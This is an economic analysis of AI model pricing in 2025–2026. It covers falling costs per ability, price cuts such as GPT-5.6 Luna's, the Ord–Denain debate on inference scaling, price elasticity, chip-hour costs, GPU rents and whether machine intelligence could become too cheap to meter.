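The measured fall can depend heavily on when the price is taken, as with GPT-5.6 Luna. A customer quoted in OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) called Luna "the closest we've come to intelligence too cheap to meter". OpenAI says that Luna matches the leading models of a year earlier at about 6% of the cost per task, a 17-fold fall. But OpenAI announced this on the day it cut Luna's price by 80%. At the launch price, five weeks earlier, the figure would have been 30%, a 3.3-fold fall.

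OpenAI attributes the cut to greater efficiency. The two savings it has quantified come to about 30%, far short of the 80% cut, although it also says load balancing reduced costs "dramatically". According to Woolf, OpenAI's own chart shows that Luna would have been worse value than DeepSeek V4 Pro without the cut. Lower costs probably made a price cut possible, and competition probably helped determine its size.

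Chinese AI prices may already be close to cost. DeepSeek cut the price of V4 Pro by 75% in late May, and an unnamed industry insider said its prices were approaching the cost of the electricity needed to generate tokens, according to Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026). If that is true, competition has little profit margin left to cut. Prices had risen earlier in the year, according to the same article.

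List prices are also noisy, and some are temporary. OpenAI's August discount on GPT-5.6 Sol, covered in Business Standard's *OpenAI cuts developer pricing for GPT-5.6 Sol model by more than 20%* (2026), was to last three months. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, sellers changed prices 252 times in November, though 83% of the models kept the same price throughout, according to overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026). There were almost as many increases as cuts, and half of the changes returned a model to a price from within the previous month. If a trend is based on the lowest price seen on any one day, a brief discount could therefore look like progress.

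### Cheap models and benchmark scores

All these measurements treat a cheap model as equally useful to an expensive one with the same score. Epoch AI doubts this, because heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. A small model may have learned to imitate solutions to typical benchmark problems, and may fail on an unusual problem that the larger model could handle. If so, part of the measured fall in price would reflect lower quality.

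In an extreme case from OpenAI's announcement, Luna outperformed Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at an estimated cost per task nearly 99% lower. Anthropic had released Fable 5 seven weeks earlier. If Luna could replace Fable 5 at everything, hardly anyone would have kept paying Fable's prices, and Anthropic would have had little reason to keep them for Fable 5.1 in September. The two models are probably comparable on some tasks and far apart on others. To measure the price difference better, companies could give both models a random sample of their real work and include the cost of checking the answers and redoing the failures.

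### Will prices keep falling?

The price of a particular ability seems to fall quickly at first and then much more slowly. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, matching GPT-3's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021 and $0.07 in October 2024. The price therefore fell about tenfold a year on average, as Altman says, but most of the fall came between September 2022 and December 2023, when it dropped from $20 to $0.20. Over the next ten months it fell less than threefold. Similarly, the price of matching GPT-4's science score fell nearly 300-fold in fourteen months and then hardly changed over the next seven.

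This pattern would help explain why Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the strongest models and 1.7-fold for the weakest. A new ability first appears in a large, inefficient model, so its cost can fall a long way. Once a very small model can do the same thing, most of the possible savings have been made. A business that already uses AI for simple work, such as sorting emails, should therefore not expect its costs to fall tenfold every year. The largest savings go to buyers who want what only the best models could do a year ago.

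The limit may come sooner for demanding work. Epoch AI thinks models below a certain size are probably too small to be good general agents, no matter how well companies distil them. Du's index of value for money, which compares quality scores with token prices, rose fourfold during 2024 but only 3.5% in 2025. However, the index excludes savings from shorter reasoning, and the 2026 price cuts suggest any pause was temporary.

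If chips remain scarce, prices could stop falling even as costs continue to drop. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

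## Why does spending on AI rise while its price falls?

Spending on AI has risen because companies' use of it has grown faster than its price has fallen. Customers have moved from asking models questions to giving them jobs that take hours. Many also switch to a better model when one appears, instead of paying less for the old one. Lower prices attract new uses too, though the available estimates don't show whether price cuts alone would raise total spending.

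### What the best models cost to run

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark on whichever model held the record at the time. That cost rose 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark, while the price of achieving a fixed score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Both can happen at once because, as Altman's logarithmic rule implies, each step up in ability multiplies the computation required. The 3- to 18-fold range is wide partly because the study had only five to seven record-holding models for each benchmark.

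The price per token explains little of the rise in spending. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in 2021, and the same price later for its first reasoning model (Watkins, 2026, *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up*). Output from GPT-6 Astra cost $50 per million tokens in September 2026. Better chips and software should have made those tokens much cheaper, but companies kept building larger models, which need more computation per token. Price cuts also tend to reach smaller models first. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the prices of GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra but not of its flagship, Sol (Constellation Research, *OpenAI cuts price of GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra*).

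The number of tokens has grown most. Reasoning models write thousands of words of working before they answer. Agents use even more tokens, because they work in many steps and reread the whole conversation at each one. Watkins cites an estimate from the research firm Gartner that agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens as a chatbot does for a standard exchange. He also describes a study of eight leading models doing software engineering, which found a ratio of about 1,000. The same task could take 30 times as many tokens on one run as on another, and the models consistently underestimated how many they would need. This makes it hard for a company whose staff use agents to predict its bill.

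### How much progress did the extra spending buy?

If records cost more and more to set, some of the measured progress in AI may reflect larger budgets instead of better technology. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by estimating how fast scores rose each year, then estimating it again with the cost of running the test held constant.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, holding cost constant cut the yearly gain among the best-value models by about half. A score of 50% would rise to 79% in a year at the full rate, but to 66% at constant cost. The yearly gain fell by only 15% in competition mathematics and 19% in software engineering. In mathematics, a model costing 10 cents to test could match what a $1 model had achieved about three months earlier.

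The "half" estimate is less certain than it sounds. When Gundlach and colleagues looked only at the seven models that had held the science record, the rate of progress was the same after they controlled for cost. Seven models are too few to settle the matter, but the record-holders may have improved nearly as fast on a fixed budget. In the larger sample, the more expensive of the good-value models score higher, but that does not by itself show that higher spending produced the progress.

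### Ord and Denain on the cost of reasoning

Toby Ord and Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI disagree about how long the extra cost lasts. They are debating reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that teaches models to reason at length. A company trains a model once and can spread that cost over all its customers, but it pays for inference every time someone uses the model. If reinforcement learning helps mainly by making longer reasoning worthwhile, each improvement makes every use more expensive.

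In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord estimated how much of the gain comes from longer reasoning. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, an early reasoning model, with the older model he assumed Anthropic had built it from. He plotted how the new model's score rose as it used more tokens, so that he could compare the two models at the same answer length. The difference at that length is the gain from training without extra inference. The rest of the gain came from reasoning for longer, in one case up to 30 times as long.

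| Benchmark | Gain at the same length, in percentage points | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that doing more reinforcement learning is a poor way for companies to avoid the running cost of more inference. In charts OpenAI published for its o1 model, 100 times as much inference raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times as much inference would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

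Scaling up reinforcement learning added little to the cost of training at first, because companies were doing so little of it. When reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds only 9% to the total training compute. Once it uses as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In October 2025, Ord thought companies were close to that point, and that most further gains would have to come from longer and more expensive inference.

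Denain replied in February 2026. He agreed that more inference often improves results more efficiently than more reinforcement learning, and that harder tasks often need more steps, which cost money. But he doubted the figure of 10,000. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, so Ord had to judge the slopes from a few unlabelled points. Better methods can also make reinforcement learning more effective. In one study Denain cites, an improved method raised scores more than twice as steeply as a standard one, though at a much smaller scale. If OpenAI's methods improved that much, Ord's 10,000 would shrink to about 100.

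Denain's other objection is that the running cost soon falls. He imagines an AI that can build a perfect web interface for a complex economic model, but only for $50,000. If the cost falls tenfold a year, the fastest rate he considers plausible, the same job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. At fivefold a year, the slow end of his range, it would cost $2,000 after two years. In his FrontierMath example, the cost of achieving the same score fell about threefold in eight months, which is close to the slow end.

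Data from Gundlach and colleagues support Denain on this point. Over twenty months, progress on AIME-type problems depended little on spending. Ord attributed 92% of the gain on mock AIME problems to longer reasoning, but the two findings are compatible because Ord measured only the step from an ordinary model to a reasoning model, when reasoning was new. The longer study also covers the period afterward, when companies learned to get the same results with smaller models and fewer tokens.

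Ord is right about buyers who always want the best available model. By the time the $50,000 job costs $500, they want a harder job done, which is also expensive. Denain is right about buyers with a particular job in mind, who can wait for its price to fall. AI laboratories are mostly the kind of buyer Ord describes, because their research needs the most capable models they have.

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord added that gains that depend on exponentially growing inputs cannot continue forever, and that adding chips would soon bring smaller gains from reinforcement learning and inference as well. Scores have risen faster since he wrote this, but they do not include the cost of reaching them, so this is only partial evidence against his forecast.

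### Longer tasks or more expensive work?

Some of the rise in cost per task comes from models doing larger tasks, as Greenblatt (2026) points out in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. Suppose an agent charges $2 for a job that would take a person an hour, and its successor charges $16 for one that would take eight hours. The cost per task has risen eightfold, but the successor is no more expensive relative to a human worker. A rising cost per task is an economic problem only if the cost of each hour's worth of work also rises.

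Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* looks for rising costs in a chart METR published for GPT-5. The chart shows how long a task each model can complete at different levels of spending, and puts human software engineers at about $120 an hour. At their most economical, the models cost between 40 cents (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) and $40 (o3) for an hour's worth of work. Near the limit of their abilities they cost much more, with Grok 4 at $13 an hour and o3 at $350.

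With GPT-5, a task that takes a person two hours cost almost 25 times as much as one that takes 45 minutes, though it was less than three times as long. The 45-minute task cost about $10, or $13 per hour of human work, while the two-hour task cost $240, or $120 per hour. GPT-5 also failed about half the time on two-hour tasks.

On the chart, models with longer time horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. He warned that METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from those of o1, an expensive model, so their true cost could be several times lower. The chart also assigns every task a budget, and many tasks may use only part of it. For both reasons, the most striking figures, those for GPT-5 and o3, seem too high. The chart is stronger evidence that each model becomes uneconomical near its own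 limit than that newer models cost more per hour.

If hourly costs at the frontier are rising, there will be a longer delay between AI being able to do a job and being cheap enough to use for it. If AI can first do a job at ten times the cost of hiring a person, and the price then falls tenfold a year, it matches the human cost after one year. If jobs that become possible a year later start at thirty times the human cost, the delay grows to about eighteen months, even though prices fall as fast as Denain hopes. So the falling price of each ability is not enough to answer Ord's question, which depends on how expensive new abilities are when they first appear.

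### When a price cut raises total spending

The *price elasticity of demand* is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If a 1% price cut leads customers to buy 2% more, the elasticity is 2 and the seller's revenue rises. If they buy only 0.5% more, the elasticity is 0.5 and revenue falls. When the elasticity is 1, the extra purchases offset the lower price and revenue stays the same.

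Large price falls magnify the difference. The table shows what would happen to a company with a $1,000 monthly AI bill if the price fell tenfold and nothing else changed.

| Elasticity | Growth in use | New monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2-fold | $316 |
| 1 | 10-fold | $1,000 |
| 1.11 | 12.9-fold | $1,288 |
| 1.5 | 31.6-fold | $3,162 |

The same threshold determines whether greater efficiency reduces the use of chips and electricity. If better software halves the computation and the price of each task, total computation rises only if customers buy more than twice as many tasks. Economists call the increase in tasks a rebound. When the rebound exceeds the saving, they call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase the use of coal.

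### How sensitive AI customers are to price

The simplest way to estimate the elasticity is to compare cheap models with expensive ones. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens bought through the marketplace OpenRouter, found that models priced 10% lower were used only 0.5% to 0.7% more. At that rate, a tenfold price cut would raise use by about 15%. But expensive models are usually better, and customers buy them despite the price, so the comparison understates how much price matters.

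*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by comparing companies that sell the same open-weight model on OpenRouter. Because the model is identical, a difference in sales is more likely to reflect a difference in price. The paper also adjusts for speed and the length of text each seller accepts.

| What they compared | Elasticity |
|---|---|
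| All models and sellers on the same day | 0.55 |
| Sellers of the same model | 1.08 |
| Sellers of the same model on the same day, after removing each seller's lasting advantages | 1.11 |

The paper's preferred estimate is the last one, but its margin of error runs from about 0.7 to 1.5, so even this is not clearly above 1. OpenRouter's software also chooses the seller for many customers, partly by price, so some of the measured response comes from the software. Customers who had to switch by themselves might respond less.

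The elasticity for the whole market should be much smaller. Suppose two companies each sell 100 million tokens a day of the same model. One cuts its price by 10%, and its sales rise to 112 million, in line with an elasticity of 1.11. If customers who left its rival buy 10 million of the extra tokens, the market has grown by only 2 million tokens, or 1%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that price cuts probably do not raise total spending in the short run.

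A study of daily prices can't measure the long-run response, because a company may take months to decide whether to use AI at all, and longer to build products around it. Rapid growth in spending does not prove that the long-run elasticity is above 1 either. If the price of a given ability fell tenfold in a year and total spending doubled, customers would have bought 20 times as much, which looks like an elasticity of 1.3. But some of them would have bought more even at the old price, because newer models could do things that earlier ones couldn't.

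### Buying better models

Customers have used much of the savings from falling prices to buy better models. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid on OpenRouter stayed roughly flat in 2025, at about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens. Over the same year, customers moved to much more capable models, and the token-weighted median score on a combined index of benchmarks rose from 0.30 to 0.44.

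Most customers still did not buy the best model. At the end of 2025, the top model scored above 0.7, but nine tenths of tokens came from models scoring about 0.6 or less. The average score of the models used was 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation, where a cheap model is often good enough. Rising prices for the best models therefore matter most to companies that use AI for difficult work, especially software development.

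Model launches show the same divide. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 at almost the same price as its predecessor. Customers upgraded, and use of the older model fell nearly as much as use of the new one rose. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model released the same month, took few customers from other models and seemed to expand the market. These comparisons cover only about twenty days on either side of each launch, so other events could have influenced them, but they suggest that customers find new uses for cheap models and move existing work to better ones.

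### Company bills in 2026

Uber's chief technology officer said in April 2026 that the company had spent its full-year AI budget in four months. According to Watkins, an agentic coding tool had spread to 5,000 engineers, at $500 to $2,000 per engineer per month. That comes to between $30 million and $120 million a year. The overspending could have happened without a price rise, because a budget based on how engineers used AI in 2025 would have been too small once they started leaving agents to work on their own.

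Use has grown even faster inside AI companies. OpenAI reported in November that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. OpenAI itself pays the cost of running the models, not the list price. Some researchers were already using more than $7,000 worth a day by September, according to ITPro. Emberson measured the growth in researchers' use, also at list prices, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. That pace can't last long, because another year of it would bring the median to nearly $10 million a day.

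Spending across the industry is rising too. In a summer 2026 interview published as *Full Transcript*, the technology analyst Azeem Azhar put customers' spending on AI at $110 billion over twelve months. Spending in June ran at an annual rate of $175 billion. His total includes what AI laboratories pay cloud companies for training, so it overstates what ordinary businesses and consumers spend.

A larger bill can still be good value. At METR's figure of $120 an hour for a software engineer, a tool that costs $500 to $2,000 a month per engineer pays for itself if it saves each one between 4 and 17 hours a month. It is hard to know whether it does, because people misjudge how much time AI saves them. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026) advises finance chiefs to look beyond the cost per token, since a cheap model may need more attempts and more human checking to finish the same job.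 OpenAI has an interest in selling its more expensive models, but the advice is sound and applies to those models too. If an agent takes three attempts at $20 each and an engineer then spends half an hour checking the result, the job costs $120, of which only $60 appears on the AI bill.

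## How cheap could machine intelligence become?

If prices keep falling at the rates measured for science and mathematics problems, a task that AI does for $10 today will cost less than a cent in three to four years. At that price, companies could include such tasks in a flat fee or give them away. But agents that work unattended can use almost unlimited computing power, and the best chips are scarce, so companies will probably keep metering the most valuable AI work. Electricity companies rejected unmetered power in the 1950s for similar reasons.

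### Strauss and nuclear power

Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, coined the phrase "too cheap to meter" in a 1954 speech to science writers. He said it was "not too much to expect" that his listeners' children would have electricity that cheap at home. In the same sentence he predicted the end of famine, effortless travel under the sea and much longer lives. *Too Cheap to Meter*, a history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian Thomas Wellock, traces what happened to the phrase.

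Strauss did not say what would generate the electricity, but he almost certainly meant fission, which powers today's reactors. Defenders of nuclear power later argued that he meant fusion, which the commission was researching in secret, but Wellock found nothing in Strauss's papers to support this. The speech dealt with fission, and when reporters asked Strauss about commercial fission power a few days later, he repeated the forecast and said the day might be "close at hand". When he revealed the fusion programme in 1955, he called it a very long-range prospect. He told the science writers that he was making the prediction as a private person, since a serious government body should not make predictions.

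Electricity companies disliked the slogan "too cheap to meter" from the start. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it "a myth", because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. If a household pays $100 a month and $20 of that is for fuel, free fuel still leaves $80 for power stations, power lines and staff. Nuclear power saves on fuel but needs expensive plants. By a common rule of thumb, about two thirds of the cost of nuclear generation is fixed, mainly interest and repayments on construction.

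High fixed costs explain why nuclear electricity was not cheap, but not why it was metered, since a utility could recover them through a flat monthly fee. Utilities meter electricity because people who pay nothing extra for each kilowatt-hour use more, for example by heating their homes with it. The utility then has to build more power stations and lines to meet peak demand.

Strauss compared his forecast to water, which he said was already too cheap to meter. Many American households paid a flat rate for water at the time. But New York City began fitting meters in homes in the late 1980s, partly to reduce waste, so a service sold at a flat rate can later be metered.

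### When a meter is worth having

A seller should stop metering when measuring and billing cost more than the waste they prevent. Suppose an AI task costs one cent to provide, and a customer who pays that price buys 100 a month but would use 300 if they were free. The extra 200 tasks would cost $2 to provide. The customer values each of them at between zero and one cent, or half a cent on average, so together they are worth $1. Removing the meter would therefore waste $1 a month. If measuring and billing cost 50 cents a month, the seller should keep the meter.

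If the task instead costs a tenth of a cent, then on the same demand curve the customer buys 280 tasks at that price, and removing the meter adds only 20. Those 20 cost two cents to provide and are worth one cent to the customer. The waste is therefore one cent a month, which is far less than the cost of billing and a hundredth of the waste when the task cost ten times as much.

AI differs from this example in two ways. Computers count tokens automatically, so metering costs very little, although customers still have to watch their bills. The example also assumes that the customer runs out of uses at 300 tasks, which may not be true of someone who uses AI agents.

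Flat fees worked for telephones because people can talk for only so many hours a day. American telephone companies commonly charged a flat monthly rate for local calls and billed long-distance calls by the minute. In December 1996, the internet provider America Online replaced its hourly charges with a fee of $19.95 a month. Members stayed online so much longer that many others got only a busy signal. The company had to offer refunds, but it added capacity and kept the flat fee.

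Several AI subscriptions have moved the other way, toward metering. In January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month ChatGPT subscription because people used it much more than expected. That June, the coding tool Cursor replaced its monthly allowance of 500 requests with $20 worth of use at the model companies' list prices. In August, Anthropic put weekly limits on its subscriptions after some customers ran Claude Code around the clock. America Online's customers mostly had to sit at their computers to use the service, but an AI subscriber can leave ten agents running overnight.

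### What an hour of chip time costs

How far the cost of AI can fall depends partly on what makes up the cost of an hour of chip time. The table breaks down this hourly cost for two Nvidia systems with 72 chips per rack: the GB200, which many data centres already run, and Vera Rubin, the newest.

| Cost per chip-hour | GB200 | Vera Rubin | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | $1.48 | $3.46 | 72–74% |
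| Building, cooling and power equipment | $0.39 | $0.85 | 18–19% |
| Electricity | $0.17 | $0.36 | 8% |
| Staff | $0.02 | $0.03 | 1% |
| Total | $2.06 | $4.70 | 100% |

The Vera Rubin prices come from Foxconn, which assembles AI servers. Foxconn estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre would cost up to $47 billion, including 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each (Wccftech, *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*). *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) puts a GB200 rack with its networking and storage at about $3.9 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that everything except the computer hardware costs $14 billion per gigawatt.

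Epoch AI converts purchase prices into yearly costs by multiplying server prices by 0.24 and building prices by 0.13. These factors account for the limited lives of the servers and buildings and the return investors expect. The electricity price is the US industrial average for June 2026, 9.17 cents per kilowatt-hour, from Wing's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026). The staff cost is a guess, based on 500 people per gigawatt at $150,000 each. Even if that guess is several times too low, staff would remain a small part of the total.

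Other estimates agree with the GB200 total. *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the cost at $1.86 per chip-hour for a company that owns very large numbers of the chips. Each chip, with its share of the supporting equipment, draws 1.87 kilowatts. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt GB200 data centre costs $8.5 billion a year, which works out at $1.81 per chip-hour. The largest uncertainty is how long the equipment stays useful. Epoch AI's estimate rises to about $13 billion a year if servers last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven.

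Tokens can get cheaper even when chip-hours get more expensive. A GB200 costs about 1.6 times as much per hour as the older H100, but running DeepSeek R1 at a moderate speed, it produces a million tokens for 8 cents, compared with 59 cents on the H100, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*. Software matters just as much. SemiAnalysis' *AI Value Capture* describes three improvements to serving software that together raised one chip's output from about 1,000 tokens a second to about 14,000.

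### Will AI cost as little as electricity?

In June 2025, Altman predicted that as data-centre production becomes automated, the cost of intelligence "should eventually converge to near the cost of electricity". Today, electricity is only about 8% of the cost of a chip-hour. Its share would be about 12% at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price implied by Foxconn's estimate of $1.3 billion a year.

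His forecast depends on automation. He imagined robots that run the whole supply chain, from mining and trucking to factories, and build more robots, chip plants and data centres. If this made everything except electricity free, a chip-hour would cost 12 or 13 times less, and a $10 task would cost about 80 cents. To get below one cent, the task would also have to use 80 times less electricity, or electricity would have to become much cheaper.

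The electricity cost could fall too. Better chips and software reduce the energy each task needs, and robots that can build data centres could presumably build power stations as well. Altman's claim is therefore a plausible guess about which cost would remain after full automation, but not an estimate of how large it would be.

Simple questions already cost very little to answer. In mid-2025, Altman put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, which costs about 0.003 cents at the industrial price. If electricity is 8% of the total cost, the whole query costs about 0.04 cents, and someone who asks 30 questions a day would cost OpenAI less than 40 cents a month to serve. An agent that works for hours uses far more electricity.

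How soon larger tasks cost only one cent depends on how fast prices fall. A task that costs $10 would need a thousandfold drop.

| Yearly fall in price | Where the rate comes from | Years from $10 to one cent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Altman's estimate | 3.0 |
| 5 times | Low end of recent estimates for a fixed score | 4.3 |
| 1.7 times | Models with the lowest science scores | 13.0 |
| 1.49 times | Better value from chips alone | 17.3 |

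Prices tend to fall quickly while an ability is new and slowly once small models have it. If the $10 task became ten times cheaper in each of the next two years and 1.7 times cheaper in each year after that, it would reach one cent in a little over six years. The table covers only tasks that AI can already do for $10. A job that costs $10,000 today would need another three years even at the fastest rate.

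### Why chips could stay expensive

The main economic objection to intelligence too cheap to meter is that chips have competing uses. Suppose a chip can spend an hour on translations worth $5 to customers, or on drug research worth $50. As long as chips are too scarce to meet all the demand from researchers, translators have to match what researchers will pay or go without. The price of a task is the chip time it needs multiplied by the chip's hourly rent. If better software cuts the chip time to a fifth while rents triple, the price falls by only 40%, and if rents rise fivefold, it doesn't fall.

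Better AI can push rents up, because a chip that does more valuable work is worth more to rent. Something like this happened in 2026. Before late 2025, most people in the industry expected rents for Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, to fall as newer chips arrived. Instead, the price of a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. According to 东方财富网's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026), Nvidia said in November that customers were renewing leases on chips of that generation at up to twice the original price, even though the unit price of using AI models was still falling. Efficiency gains had evidently outpaced the rise in rents.

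Current rents are far above the cost of owning a chip. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200, a close relative of the GB200, at $9.52 an hour in late November. That is more than four times the total in the cost table, so anyone renting at that price was paying mostly for scarcity. Electricity would be less than 2% of the price. Large customers with long contracts pay less, and SemiAnalysis lists a standard retail rate of $4 for the GB200.

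That scarcity had begun to ease. Contract rents for the newer B300 and GB300 fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). SpaceX, which rents out chips and trains its own models, cut its rate for small groups of Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200 and B300) from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to SpaceX资讯's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (2026). SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that rents were falling for groups of about 5,000 chips or fewer but rising for some tightly connected clusters, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026).

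The fall came mostly from new supply. Nvidia and its partners were preparing more than 600 megawatts of capacity, mostly for contracts of one to three years. SpaceX was building three gigawatts, and new US export rules had forced owners to find other tenants for about 300 megawatts. Shortages normally end this way, because companies respond to high rents by building until rents approach the cost of adding more chips. But Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so if demand keeps growing faster than expected, scarcity could last for many years.

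A shortage of electricity can prolong it. Epoch AI reports that data centres' power requirements have been roughly doubling every year, and SemiAnalysis found that the rush for chips had also driven up the price of gas turbines. Since electricity is a small part of the cost, companies can afford to pay much more for it. A chip that rents for $9.52 an hour and draws 1.87 kilowatts earns about $5 per kilowatt-hour, more than 50 times the industrial price, so its owner would rather pay several times the usual rate than leave it idle. If power stations and grid connections can't keep up with demand, the price of electricity could therefore rise towards the value of AI work, contrary to Altman's prediction.

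### Compute and wages in the long run

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, argues in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) that compute would keep a positive price even if shortages of chips and power stations ended. He assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work, given enough compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit.

In his model, people or computers can do any piece of work:

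work done = human labour + compute ÷ α

Here α is the amount of compute needed to replace one unit of human labour. He calls work a *bottleneck* if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, unless its price rises without limit. His examples include energy production and logistics. Other work, perhaps hospitality or the arts, is *supplementary*. Since people are limited in number, computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work, though people may continue to do some of it alongside them. If all work is a bottleneck, total output becomes:

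output = A × (compute + the compute needed to replace all workers)

*A* is a constant here, not algorithmic efficiency. Each extra unit of compute adds *A* to output, however much compute there already is, because that unit can be spread across every bottleneck at once. In a competitive market, the price of a unit of compute therefore settles at *A* and never reaches zero.

The same equation implies that workers earn the value of the compute they save. If it takes two chip-hours to replace an hour of an accountant's work, and each chip-hour produces $3, the accountant earns $6 an hour. People who do supplementary work that nobody has automated earn less than it would cost to replace them, because employers would otherwise use computers.

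Nobody knows how high such wages would be. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 calculations a second. A GB200 performs about 5 × 10^15 at the precision often used for inference, so matching a brain would take between 2 and 200 chips. Using SemiAnalysis's figure for the cost of ownership, those chips would cost $4 to $370 an hour. AI might also need much more or much less computation than a brain to do the same job.

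Restrepo shows that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. He accepts that this argument fails if workers had to compete with AI for land or other scarce resources. Labour's share of income would still fall towards zero, because compute would keep growing while the number of workers would not.

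The path to this outcome depends on what holds automation back. If compute is the limit, its value falls steadily towards *A*. If algorithms are the limit, the value of compute can jump whenever a discovery lets AI do a new kind of valuable work, because every chip then has a better use. The rise in rents in 2026, as coding agents became popular, looks like a small example of the second case.

One of the two assumptions that matter most for Restrepo's price of intelligence is that computers can also do physical work, by controlling machines. If AI could do only desk work, and the number of builders and nurses stayed fixed, the economy would soon need more physical work rather than more thinking. Extra thinking would then add little to output, and its price could fall much further.

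The other assumption is that α stops falling at some level above zero. It surely must, but that level might be very low. The eventual price of an hour's worth of human work is *A* × α, which could be $100 or a hundredth of a cent. So Restrepo's result rules out free intelligence, but intelligence could still become too cheap to be worth billing for.

### Profits and training costs

Part of today's cost is profit. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 74.8% in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports an estimate by Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, that Nvidia's gross profit makes up about 29% of all spending on AI data centres. If competitors forced Nvidia to sell at cost, data centres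 would become about 1.4 times cheaper. This is an upper limit, since the profit also pays for designing the next chips. The saving could happen only once, and it would be smaller than the saving from a year of progress in algorithms at the recent pace.

Model companies also have to recover the cost of training. Suppose a company spends $5 billion to train a model and sells 10 quadrillion tokens before replacing it. Training then adds 50 cents to the cost of every million tokens, while running DeepSeek R1 on a GB200 costs 8 cents per million. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training frontier models has been rising 3.5-fold a year, so unless token sales grow as quickly, the training cost per token will rise.

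Because this cost does not depend on use, a company can recover it through subscriptions or advertising instead of charging by use. The cost keeps the newest models expensive for a while, but it has much less effect on the price of abilities that open-weight models have matched, because those abilities sell for close to the cost of running the models.

### Which uses could go unmetered?

AI is most likely to be unmetered for uses such as questions, translations and short drafts, where a person has to ask for each answer and read it. Even someone who asked 300 questions a day, ten times as many as in the earlier example, would cost less than $4 a month to serve, which a modest subscription could cover. Small models that run on a customer's own phone or laptop need no meter, because the customer has already bought the chip.

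These simple uses are also protected from competition for the newest chips, because they can run on old ones. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found that median posted rents for the oldest group of chips fell from $1.77 an hour in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026, while those for the newest group more than doubled. (The mix of chips on offer also changed, so the figures are not a pure comparison of prices.)

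Agents are much harder to offer for a flat fee. One agent that ran DeepSeek R1 on a GB200 around the clock, reading eight tokens for every one it wrote, would cost roughly $100 a month. An expensive subscription might cover that, but a customer could start a hundred agents, which would cost roughly $10,000 a month. Falling prices don't remove this problem if customers respond by running more agents. Companies are therefore likely to charge for agents by the token or by the task, or to sell a flat fee with a usage limit, which still requires metering, though most customers never notice it.

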